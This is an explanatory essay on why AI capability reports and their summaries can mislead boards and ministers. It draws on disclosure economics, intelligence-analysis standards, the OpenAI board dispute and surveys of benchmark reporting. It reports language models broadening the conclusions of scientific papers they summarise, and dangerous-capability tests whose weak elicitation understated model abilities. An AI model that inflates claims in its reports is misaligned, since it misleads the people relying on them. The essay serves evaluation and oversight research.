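Capability reports rely heavily on the worst of these expressions, "cannot rule out". In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level for hacking. A company could truthfully say that whether it thought the probability was 3% or 60%, and a government would need to respond very differently in each case.

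### Summaries written by language models

An official with a 200-page system card may ask a chatbot to shorten it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested what happens to the scope of a claim when a model does this. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

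- turning a finding about particular people into one about a whole category
- turning the past tense into the present
- turning a description into a recommendation

In one case, the original paper reported that specific weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young patients. In the model's summary, this became a claim that the drug was an effective and safe option for young people with the disease.

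The odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the originals. When ChatGPT-4o summarised 100 medical abstracts, it broadened the conclusions of 48 and narrowed those of 3. Random errors would have been split more evenly. Results varied widely between models, and summaries by the Claude models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested did not differ significantly from the originals.

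When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly double those with a plain request. DeepSeek broadened 29 of the 100 medical abstracts when asked simply for a summary and 67 when asked to be accurate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its count fell from 14 to 8. The odds were 76% lower when *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was set to zero instead of 0.7.

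Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by three of the models with summaries by specialists in a medical digest. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. But the specialists were writing for other experts, and a press office might have done worse.

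Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and developers have released several generations since, so their percentages can't be used to predict how a current model behaves. The problem may persist, though, because most of the newer models in the study broadened conclusions more than the older ones did. An office that uses a model for briefings can repeat the test on its own documents by having two people count how often the model broadens a claim and how often it narrows one.

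A claim broader than the test results support can slant a summary in either direction. If a model broke into one simulated network with no human defenders, writing that "the model can break into company networks" slants the summary upward. If it failed in 20 attempts on a small budget, writing that "the model cannot do this" slants it downward.

### Rules for writing the summary

American intelligence agencies also write for powerful people with little time. After the September 11 attacks and a flawed estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required checks on whether their analysts expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out the resulting rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, contains nine standards for analysts' work. One of them ties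 each term for likelihood to a range:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also separate likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the evidence for the judgement. A tester might think it 70% likely that a model can do something, but have low confidence in that figure because the only test lasted four days. ODNI forbids analysts to put the two in the same sentence, where a reader could easily merge them. The AISI directors' warning that Burnham read to MPs doesn't make the distinction clear. It gives no percentage for the claim that AI "could" outpace human control, and a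 listener can't tell whether "highly uncertain" describes the odds or the evidence.

Several other intelligence standards would suit capability reports with little change. Analysts must distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements, assess plausible alternative explanations, acknowledge significant contrary information, and explain how a judgement differs from the previous one. An ombudsman hears complaints from analysts who think a product is biased. ODNI and the agencies review samples of finished work against the standards. These reviews show whether analysts follow the standards, but not whether presidents understand the finished work.

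A minister who reads only the words in the table may still not realise that "very unlikely" covers anything up to one chance in five, a risk few people would accept for a catastrophe. The simplest remedy is to print the number beside the word every time. The usual objection, which is fair, is that "70%" sounds too exact for a guess made after four days of testing. Authors can address this by giving a range and a sentence on where the number came from. If a report says only "may", readers cannot work out what probability was meant.

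A table that links each claim to its evidence makes dropped caveats easier to spot. For the invented finding, it could look like this:

| Claim in the summary | Evidence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone, the model completes about 18% of such tasks | 9 of 50 tasks, one attempt each; range 10% to 31% | Measurement |
| It has not clearly improved on its predecessor | 9 tasks against 7; this test would miss a doubling about 60% of the time | Inference |
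| A longer test would probably have raised the score | The testers' estimate of about 70%; nobody ran a longer test | Judgement |

A principal who can't assess the evidence can still see that the third claim rests on opinion, and can ask whose.

Another remedy is to commission two summaries, one making the strongest honest case that the model is dangerous and the other making the strongest honest case that it isn't. The difference between them shows how far honest readings of the evidence can diverge. If the board or minister would make the same decision based on either summary, the slant in each matters little. The risk is that a board settles on a middle position when the evidence heavily favours one side, and so gives a weak case more weight than it deserves.

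There is much less evidence for these remedies than for the problem. The best evidence comes from the 2014 cancer experiment, where the clinicians who gave the lower ratings had read abstracts that Boutron and colleagues rewrote to remove the spin. Plain rewriting therefore has some effect on expert readers. The case for claim tables and opposing summaries rests mostly on common sense.

### When a board hears from one person

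Better summaries don't help directors if the person briefing them controls what information they receive. Former OpenAI directors say this happened before November 2023, when the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI reinstated him within days. On safety, the dispute was about what Altman had told directors about the company's procedures, not about test scores.

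Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, said in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that he had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. She said he gave the board inaccurate information on several occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors had practically no way to know how well those processes worked. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

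*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives more specific examples. It reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned the committee had approved only one. It also reports that he did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. If the account is right, a director could have checked the false statement about the enhancements against the committee's decisions. An omission like the one about India is harder to catch, because a director has to know that something happened before asking about it.

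Toner said that Altman could offer an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case, but that the cases together destroyed the directors' trust. In October 2023 two executives described their own experiences to the board and sent screenshots and documents. Until then, Altman, the chief executive, had been the board's main source of information about the company.

OpenAI gave a different account in March 2024, when it published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of the dismissal. 9to5Mac (2024) reported that the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI added that the directors had acted within their discretion but without a full inquiry, that they had given Altman no chance to address their concerns, and that his conduct "did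 not mandate removal". Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that the company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment when Toner's interview appeared that May. The two accounts overlap more than they first seem to, because Toner also denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, and directors can lose trust in what they hear about safety procedures without believing that any product is unsafe.

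Sworn testimony followed in 2026, when Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit over OpenAI's shift from a non-profit to a profit-making structure went to trial. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "no". Her evidence concerns what he told an executive, so it supports Toner's account only indirectly. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) adds that Murati had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced extreme concern that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it. Zilis works for one of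 Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Murati now runs her own AI company.

When Musk's lawyer put the accusations of dishonesty to Altman, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about the company's structure and did not depend on what the board had heard about GPT-4.

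Under either account, the directors could have settled the question of the three enhancements by asking the safety committee. That is the argument for letting boards and ministers question evaluators directly, without executives present, and see the documents their answers are based on. A director without technical training can still ask the testers which sentence of the summary they would have written differently, or what they wanted to test but could not.

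## What should a reader infer from results a report leaves out?

A reader can reason about why somebody withheld a result without seeing it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and buyers, and their models apply with little change to an AI developer and a board. In the simplest model, a report's author knows a result and wants the reader to think well of the product. The author may withhold the result but may not lie about it.

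Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist selling boxes that hold 0 to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says a box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer will conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

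Suppose that a test grades a model's safety from 1 to 4, that each grade is equally likely, and that the board knows the developer has the result. If every developer kept quiet, the board would assume the average, 2.5. Developers with a 3 or a 4 would do better to publish, so the board would take silence to mean a 1 or a 2, with an average of 1.5. Developers with a 2 would then publish as well, leaving only those with a 1, whose grade the board could infer from their silence. Economists call this *unravelling*.

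*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved a general version. An author can always publish everything, so no author will accept an estimate lower than the full evidence would support. The reader's estimates are therefore never too low. A reader who understands the author's motives is also right on average, so every estimate must be exactly right.

Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. In this setting, it adds nothing. But his buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A board reading a system card can rarely verify that the developer has reported everything it knows.

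### When there may have been no test

Developers sometimes have no result to report for innocent reasons, such as the testers running out of time, the model refusing the questions, or nobody having built a suitable test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the same problem in company accounts. He asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without changing the earnings themselves. He concluded that investors can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like one with no news.

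A small example shows how much this protects the author. Suppose results fall evenly between 0 and 1, higher results suit the author, and a result exists with probability *q*. The author publishes results above some cut-off *t* and hides the rest. After silence, the reader has to average over two possibilities. With probability 1 − *q* there was no test, and the best guess is 0.5. With probability *q* × *t* there was a test with a result below *t*, and the best guess is *t*/2. An author whose result is exactly *t* must gain nothing by publishing it, so *t* has to equal the reader's estimate after silence:

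*t* = [(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *q* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *t*]

The solution is *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that a result exists (*q*) | Cut-off, and estimate after silence (*t*) | How often the author is silent | Share of silences that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | never | none |

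At *q* = 0.5, a missing result lowers the reader's estimate only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.41, and the worst 41% of results are never published. A developer that withholds a score of 0.05 gets the same estimate as one that withholds 0.40. Developers that ran no test are slightly underrated, because their expected score is 0.5. The reader's estimates are right on average but can be badly wrong for a particular model. A reader who averaged only the published results would do worse, estimating 0.71 when the true average is 0.5.

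Publishing can also have a downside, for example when details of a biological test might help an attacker, and some results then stay hidden even if everyone knows they exist. If the downside to the author equals a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, the bottom fifth of results go unpublished. Readers would estimate an unpublished result at 0.1, so an author with a result of 0.2 would gain 0.1 by publishing it, just enough to offset the downside.

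All of this assumes that the reader knows which answer the author wants. A developer that hopes to stay below a hacking threshold will hide high capability scores instead of low ones, so the reader should raise the estimate when a result is missing. If the reader thinks the two motives are equally likely, results hidden for being low and results hidden for being high cancel out, and the best estimate for a missing result is 0.5 whatever *q* is. Each kind of author can then safely hide half of all results, even from a reader who is certain that the test took place.

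### When the reader has room for only a few results

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data, which is roughly the position of a minister with a one-page summary. The seller reports the *k* most favourable pieces. The buyer expects this and assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported.

If ten independent results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best three will typically be about 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73, which average 0.82. A reader who knows there were ten can infer that the other seven lie below 0.73 and average about 0.36. The overall estimate is then (3 × 0.82 + 7 × 0.36) / 10, or about 0.50, which is correct. A reader who wrongly believes there were five results gets 0.64, and one who believes there were only three gets 0.82. So a summary that shows only the best results need not mislead anyone who knows how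 many results there were. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify that number, but left it to others.

### When the author chooses the test

Even when a report includes every result, the reader has reason to worry about how its author chose the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of an investigation to a judge but may decide what to investigate and how. The numbers in that example apply directly to a board deciding whether to approve an AI model.

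Suppose that 30% of models are safe, and that the board approves a model if it is at least 50% confident of its safety. With no test, it approves nothing. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% that are safe. But the developer can do better with a test that passes every safe model and three sevenths of the unsafe ones:

| Out of 100 models | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 safe | 30 | 0 |
| 70 unsafe | 30 | 40 |

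Half of the models that pass are safe, which just meets the board's standard, so the board approves 60 of the 100 models. The developer has published every result truthfully, and the board knows exactly how the test works.

This test doesn't make the board's decisions any more accurate. If the board had rejected every model without testing, it would have been right about 70 of them. With the test, it is still right about 70: the 30 safe models it approves and the 40 unsafe ones it rejects. A stricter standard would help. If the board required 90% confidence that a model was safe, the developer could get only about one in 21 unsafe models approved, and the board would be right about 97% of the time.

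A developer can produce a slanted test without rigging anything, because a test with weak elicitation will pass many models that a determined attacker could misuse. The developer also doesn't need to know in advance how a model will do, because weak elicitation makes models more likely to pass on average.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a report's author commits to a test and then reports whatever it finds, roughly as medical researchers do when they register a trial before enrolling patients. That is a strong assumption, but relaxing it doesn't give the author more power over a reader like this one, because they show that the author gains at least as much in their model as from any other form of communication, including vague claims and selective silence. A board with these beliefs and this standard will therefore approve at most 60% of the time. If a developer wins approval more often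 than that, the board must have misunderstood the evidence.

A board may also be unsure whether the testers were free to report what they found. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank whose announcement is sometimes genuine and sometimes dictated by a political leader, and the firm that reads it can't tell which. The same could happen with a test report. Suppose the test is perfect, but there is a three-in-seven chance that the developer dictated a pass. A pass then leaves the board 50% confident, as the weak test did. If the chance of interference is one in five, a pass leaves the board 68% confident.

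### Claims that nobody can check

Many sentences in a capability report aren't results. For example, no reader can verify "Our experts judged the model's help to be modest." Grossman's example of an unverifiable claim is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say what "best" means.

Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, because the speaker loses no more by making a false one than a true one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a sensible listener can learn from them only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

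Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a minister wants restrictions to match it. The evaluator wants restrictions 0.1 stricter. If the minister believed exact figures, an evaluator who found 0.4 would report 0.5, so exact figures aren't credible. But the minister can believe a report of "low" for anything below 0.3 or "high" for anything above. The minister responds with restrictions at the middle of each range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An evaluator who finds exactly 0.3 wants restrictions of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below that finding the evaluator prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so the evaluator has no reason to misreport.

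An evaluator can credibly distinguish as many as five grades of danger if the gap between its preferences and the reader's shrinks to 0.02, but nothing it says is informative if the gap grows to 0.25. A developer's statements are also uninformative if it wants approval whatever the truth is, because it would give the same reassurance every time.

This probably understates what real statements convey. Experiments suggest that many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it, and a false statement to a regulator can bring penalties. Still, the model gives a reason to be suspicious of a number from an expert with a stake in the outcome when nothing verifiable supports it. A principal may learn no more from "we put the risk at 12%" than from "we think the risk is low".

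### How real readers treat silence

The readers in these models are much better than most people at inferring what an omission means. Little (2023), an overview of formal work on persuasion, considers only readers who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, which people in laboratory experiments often don't do.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which one player held private information and could share it with another player or withhold it. The informed players shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But this did not lead to full disclosure, because many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence when they had no repeated feedback. The informed players seem to have understood this, since their guesses about how receivers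 would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

In the earlier example, a trusting reader would take silence to mean 0.5, and authors would respond by hiding every result below that. If a test exists half the time, the true average when a report is silent is 0.42, so the reader overestimates by 0.08. If a test exists 90% of the time, the true average is 0.30 and the overestimate is 0.20. Trusting silence therefore leads to the largest errors where testing is routine, as it now is for hacking and biology at the largest developers.

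A game with such simple rules can't show how a minister with expert staff would behave. But the players had an easier task in one respect, because they knew there was information to disclose, whereas nobody tells a minister which result is missing from a table. Boards also get very little feedback that might teach them to be suspicious, since they consider only a few models a year and seldom learn what a missing test would have shown.

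An article on VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". For capability reports, the obvious way to do this is to require the summary to list every expected test with either a result or a reason for not giving one, such as "not run", "stopped early" or "withheld for security".

### What the principal has to find out

The size of the discount depends on how many tests the author ran and how many they reported. Its direction depends on which answer the author wanted to this question. For a reassuring result, the principal also needs to know how often a model with the dangerous ability would pass the same test. Testers can estimate this by running the test on a model known to have the ability. The principal then needs a rough estimate, made before seeing the report, of how likely the model was to have the ability. In the board's example, a pass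 should make the board 50% confident that the model is safe if 30% of models are safe, but 79% confident if 61.5% are.

A principal who can't obtain one of these facts can try a high and a low guess. If *q* is 0.5, the expected value of an omitted result is 0.41, and if *q* is 0.9, it is 0.24. The principal needs to ask the author more about that fact only if the two guesses would lead to different decisions.

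The most useful question is probably "Did you run any test of this ability that isn't in the report?" An author who ran none can say so, while one who is hiding a bad result must disclose it, lie or decline to answer, and a refusal is much more suspicious than a blank in a table. The question restores much of the pressure to disclose that drives unravelling, provided that someone can check the answer and a false one has consequences. Otherwise an author can falsely answer "no" without risk, and the reader can't rely on that answer either.

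## Are published AI capability reports slanted, and in which direction?

Developers' scores on ordinary benchmarks are probably slightly too high on average, and their tests for dangerous abilities have probably understated those abilities, but the evidence for either is thin. Surveys of published reports have mostly measured how much the reports leave out and how often two organisations give different scores for the same model. Neither measures slant, because a report can omit its settings and still give a fair score, and two organisations can disagree without either scoring consistently higher. If a developer and an outside tester differ by 10 points on every test, but each gives the higher score half the time, the differences show no slant in either direction.

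The largest survey is part of *Evaluation Cards*, which applied its proposed reporting format to public results in June 2026. It covers 101,955 results, contributed by 30 organisations, for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no second score to compare it with. Results reported only by the developer were most common for tests of *agents*, models that carry out tasks by themselves (15.1%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

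### When two reporters disagree

*Evaluation Cards* also looked at cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. It measured the spread as

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale)

and flagged anything above 5%, which means 5 points on a test marked out of 100. Of 181 such groups, 94 exceeded the limit, or 51.9%. As a share of all pairings with more than one reporter, the figure is only 7.2%, so a summary could truthfully describe disagreement as common or as rare.

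The formula subtracts the lowest score from the highest, so the result is the same whichever score came from the developer. None of the survey's three headline findings is about whether developers' scores tend to be higher. The 51.9% is therefore not evidence of slant in either direction.

Some individual cases don't fit the suspicion that developers inflate their own scores. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. The lowest comes from LLM Stats, a site that collects developers' own scores, and the highest from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests. For Llama 3.2 on the MMLU-Pro test, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact 61.8%. Meta developed the model, so a developer's self-interest can't explain the 41-point gap between these two outside organisations. They may have tested different sizes of Llama 3.2.

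Chance accounts for some of the disagreement. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, two careful runs would differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time, and the 5% limit doesn't account for this. Some of the groups may also compare different tests, because the software that matched benchmark names across sources was right for only 77.4% of a hand-checked sample.

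Testers running the same benchmark on the same model can still use different settings or access the model through different companies. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which the choice of company caused the largest differences in scores.

### What the reports leave out

To rerun a test, a checker needs to know its settings. *Evaluation Cards* looked for two basic ones, temperature and maximum output length, and for tests of agents it also looked for the harness, the test plan and the limits on the run. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. On 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may arise because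 the survey took many results directly from testing software, which can record settings that a developer's blog post usually omits.

Developers also copy scores from other reports. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers reran the rival models under the same conditions as their own in only 8 of the reports, and copied some or all of the comparison scores in 22. Copying makes a comparison harder to interpret, but it doesn't have to favour the new model, because the rivals' developers presumably chose flattering conditions too. Only 8 of the 40 reports included any test run by a third party.

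Reports on dangerous abilities have gaps of their own. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, asks developers to explain:

- which threat a test is relevant to, and what result would raise or remove concern
- how they built and scored the test
- which version of the model they tested, with what safeguards and elicitation
- how the model performed, with the uncertainty
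- how people performed on the same test
- how the results led to the conclusion, and what would have changed it

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. At most 23 of STREAM's 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

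Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, so the developers could fill many gaps by copying one another. None of the reports met the other seven. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. The lack of such a statement matters most for slant, because a developer that hasn't said in advance what would count as dangerous can explain away whatever it finds.

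The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so these scores can't show whether a developer ignored the standard. All three graders had helped to write it. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available and let the companies' safety teams challenge the grades before finalizing them. Some other companies had published too little to compare, or nothing at all.

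In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 against a checklist. It covers who the testers are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also covers the justifications, assumptions and limitations behind the test. Each item scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if the report covered it minimally and 2 if the report covered it fully.

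| What the report should cover | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was tested | 1.25 |
| How it was tested | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the testers are | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How testers were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. The worst-covered item is the one a principal would need to judge the testers' independence. Outsiders did no better on it than developers, and all seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero. As with STREAM, the scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the tests, so a report could earn full marks by admitting that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

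### Reasons for leaving things out

A developer can have good reasons to leave details out of a report. Reed and colleagues suggest that sample questions might reveal something useful to a weapon-maker, or end up in a future model's training data and spoil the test. Elicitation details might help an attacker or have commercial value. One evaluator told Staufer and colleagues that some reports omit details about the testers because their writers lack time or think the technical details are enough to show the work's quality.

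These reasons explain only part of what is missing. Publishing the number of questions in a test, the size of the error or the scores of human experts would rarely help anyone make a weapon, and some of these figures are already in the benchmark's published paper. The danger of biological details also can't explain why developers leave the temperature setting out of a mathematics result. When an independent body sees the hazardous details instead of the public, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to include that body's statement. Reed and colleagues counted a criterion as met if a developer cited security and a third party vouched for the withheld material. They also suggest publishing one sample question with the name of the pathogen blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 report.

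A developer can also have a sensible reason not to commit to a fixed passing score, because the science is young and a judgement based on many kinds of evidence may be better than a rigid rule. Reed and colleagues accept this, but argue that a developer can publish an indicative set of results that would worry it and still change its mind later.

Gaps like these make slant possible and hard to detect, but they don't show which way it runs.

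### Do developers' scores run higher?

To find a direction, somebody has to subtract an outsider's score from the developer's and keep the sign. Epoch AI published the numbers for this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. It took the strongest model from each of eight developers for which it had run its own test:

| Model | Self-reported | Epoch AI's test | Difference |
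|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Six of the eight self-reported scores are higher, and the average difference across all eight is 0.7 points. This is weak evidence of a slant, since eight tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads about one time in seven. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Without that figure, the average difference rises to 1.1 points.

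Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own score and the developer's for any model, and concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The data rule out large exaggerations for these models on this test. But each of Epoch AI's scores had a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so only gaps of at least about 4 to 6 points counted as significant. If every developer had overstated its score by one point, probably none of the eight comparisons would have shown a significant difference.

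Donahue's *About This Project* describes a broader comparison, made during a fellowship at SPAR, a research programme on AI safety and governance. It matched self-reported scores with independent ones and examined American and Chinese developers separately. According to SPAR, the self-reported scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with no statistical difference between the two countries.

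An average overstatement of 5.0 points would be a substantial upward slant, but the project's own account of its methods gives reasons for caution. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a pair of scores that differ by 0.2 points as typical of the average overstatement, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0. Only 15 benchmarks had enough matched data. An internal audit found 27 problems, including a tendency to select the reasoning versions of models. If an outsider tested the ordinary version and the developer reported the reasoning version, the developer's score would be higher without any exaggeration. The direction of the 5.0-point gap matches the Epoch AI figures, but its size isn't reliable enough to use as a correction.

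Larger gaps do occur. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics questions. Hashnode Hub's *OpenAI’s o3 Model Underperforms in Independent Math Benchmark, Raising Transparency Concerns* reports that Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version OpenAI released, and that the December figure may have come from a more powerful configuration. If so, the claim could be true, but of a system that customers couldn't buy. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in settings.

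Developers may also report higher scores than outside evaluators because the outsiders make mistakes. A developer knows which prompt and settings suit its model, while an outsider uses the same setup for every model. If the outsider's connection fails or its software misreads an answer, the score usually falls. In these cases, the developer's score is closer to the truth.

The best-known dispute about upward slant concerned Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, as finding that companies had tested several variants of a model to fit a particular benchmark. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the paper's conclusions. Publishing only the best of many private variants would inflate a model's ranking even if every vote were genuine, as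 with the ten setups in the earlier example.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. Chan calls this the easiest way to make a model look good, but noted in 2024 that developers rarely skipped the standard tests any more. Claims about the scores may be a bigger problem. *Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that a slightly higher average across many tasks doesn't show that a model is better at most of them, which is what readers take "state of the art" to mean.

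### Do safety tests make models look weaker?

A developer benefits from a low score when a high one would bring restrictions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices, argued in June 2025 that their tests for dangerous abilities understated what their models could do. His AI Lab Watch essay, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticizes both how developers elicit their models' abilities and how they interpret the results.

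On elicitation, his examples include some very large gaps:

- Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks and the earlier Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.
- Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72.

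Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that weak elicitation happens and can matter a great deal, but not how common it is. Anthropic had warned that its research scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed the reason was Anthropic's weaker elicitation, but allowed that there might be a good explanation the company hadn't given. He also thought that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but complained that Meta's tests could not have shown this.

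Even without a representative sample, there is reason to expect these errors to mostly lower scores, because poor elicitation lowers a score and almost never raises one. OpenAI acknowledged this in its o3 report, which described its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model might do. Other errors, such as contamination, raise scores, so the net direction still depends on the test.

On interpretation, he complains that developers published strong results and then declared the model safe without explaining why. OpenAI reported results from four biology tests for o3. It described one as close to *saturation*, the point where a test is too easy to distinguish between strong models, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its Deep Research system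 solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged this too low to indicate danger but didn't say what score would.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro report had a similar gap. It compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the six comparisons favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers could not have told from the original report that the model was near expert level.

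The o3 report used a test format that hid an improvement. On a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which built the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use this harder version after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't fairly be accused of avoiding it. But a board that read only the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

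The developers can reasonably defend their conclusions. Answering written questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so a model could outscore experts on a written test and still be little help to a novice in the laboratory. Developers may also have unpublished evidence, and Stein-Perlman accepts that some of their unexplained decisions might be justified. But this defence works equally well for any score, however high, and a written test supports a developer's conclusion only if some result could have changed it.

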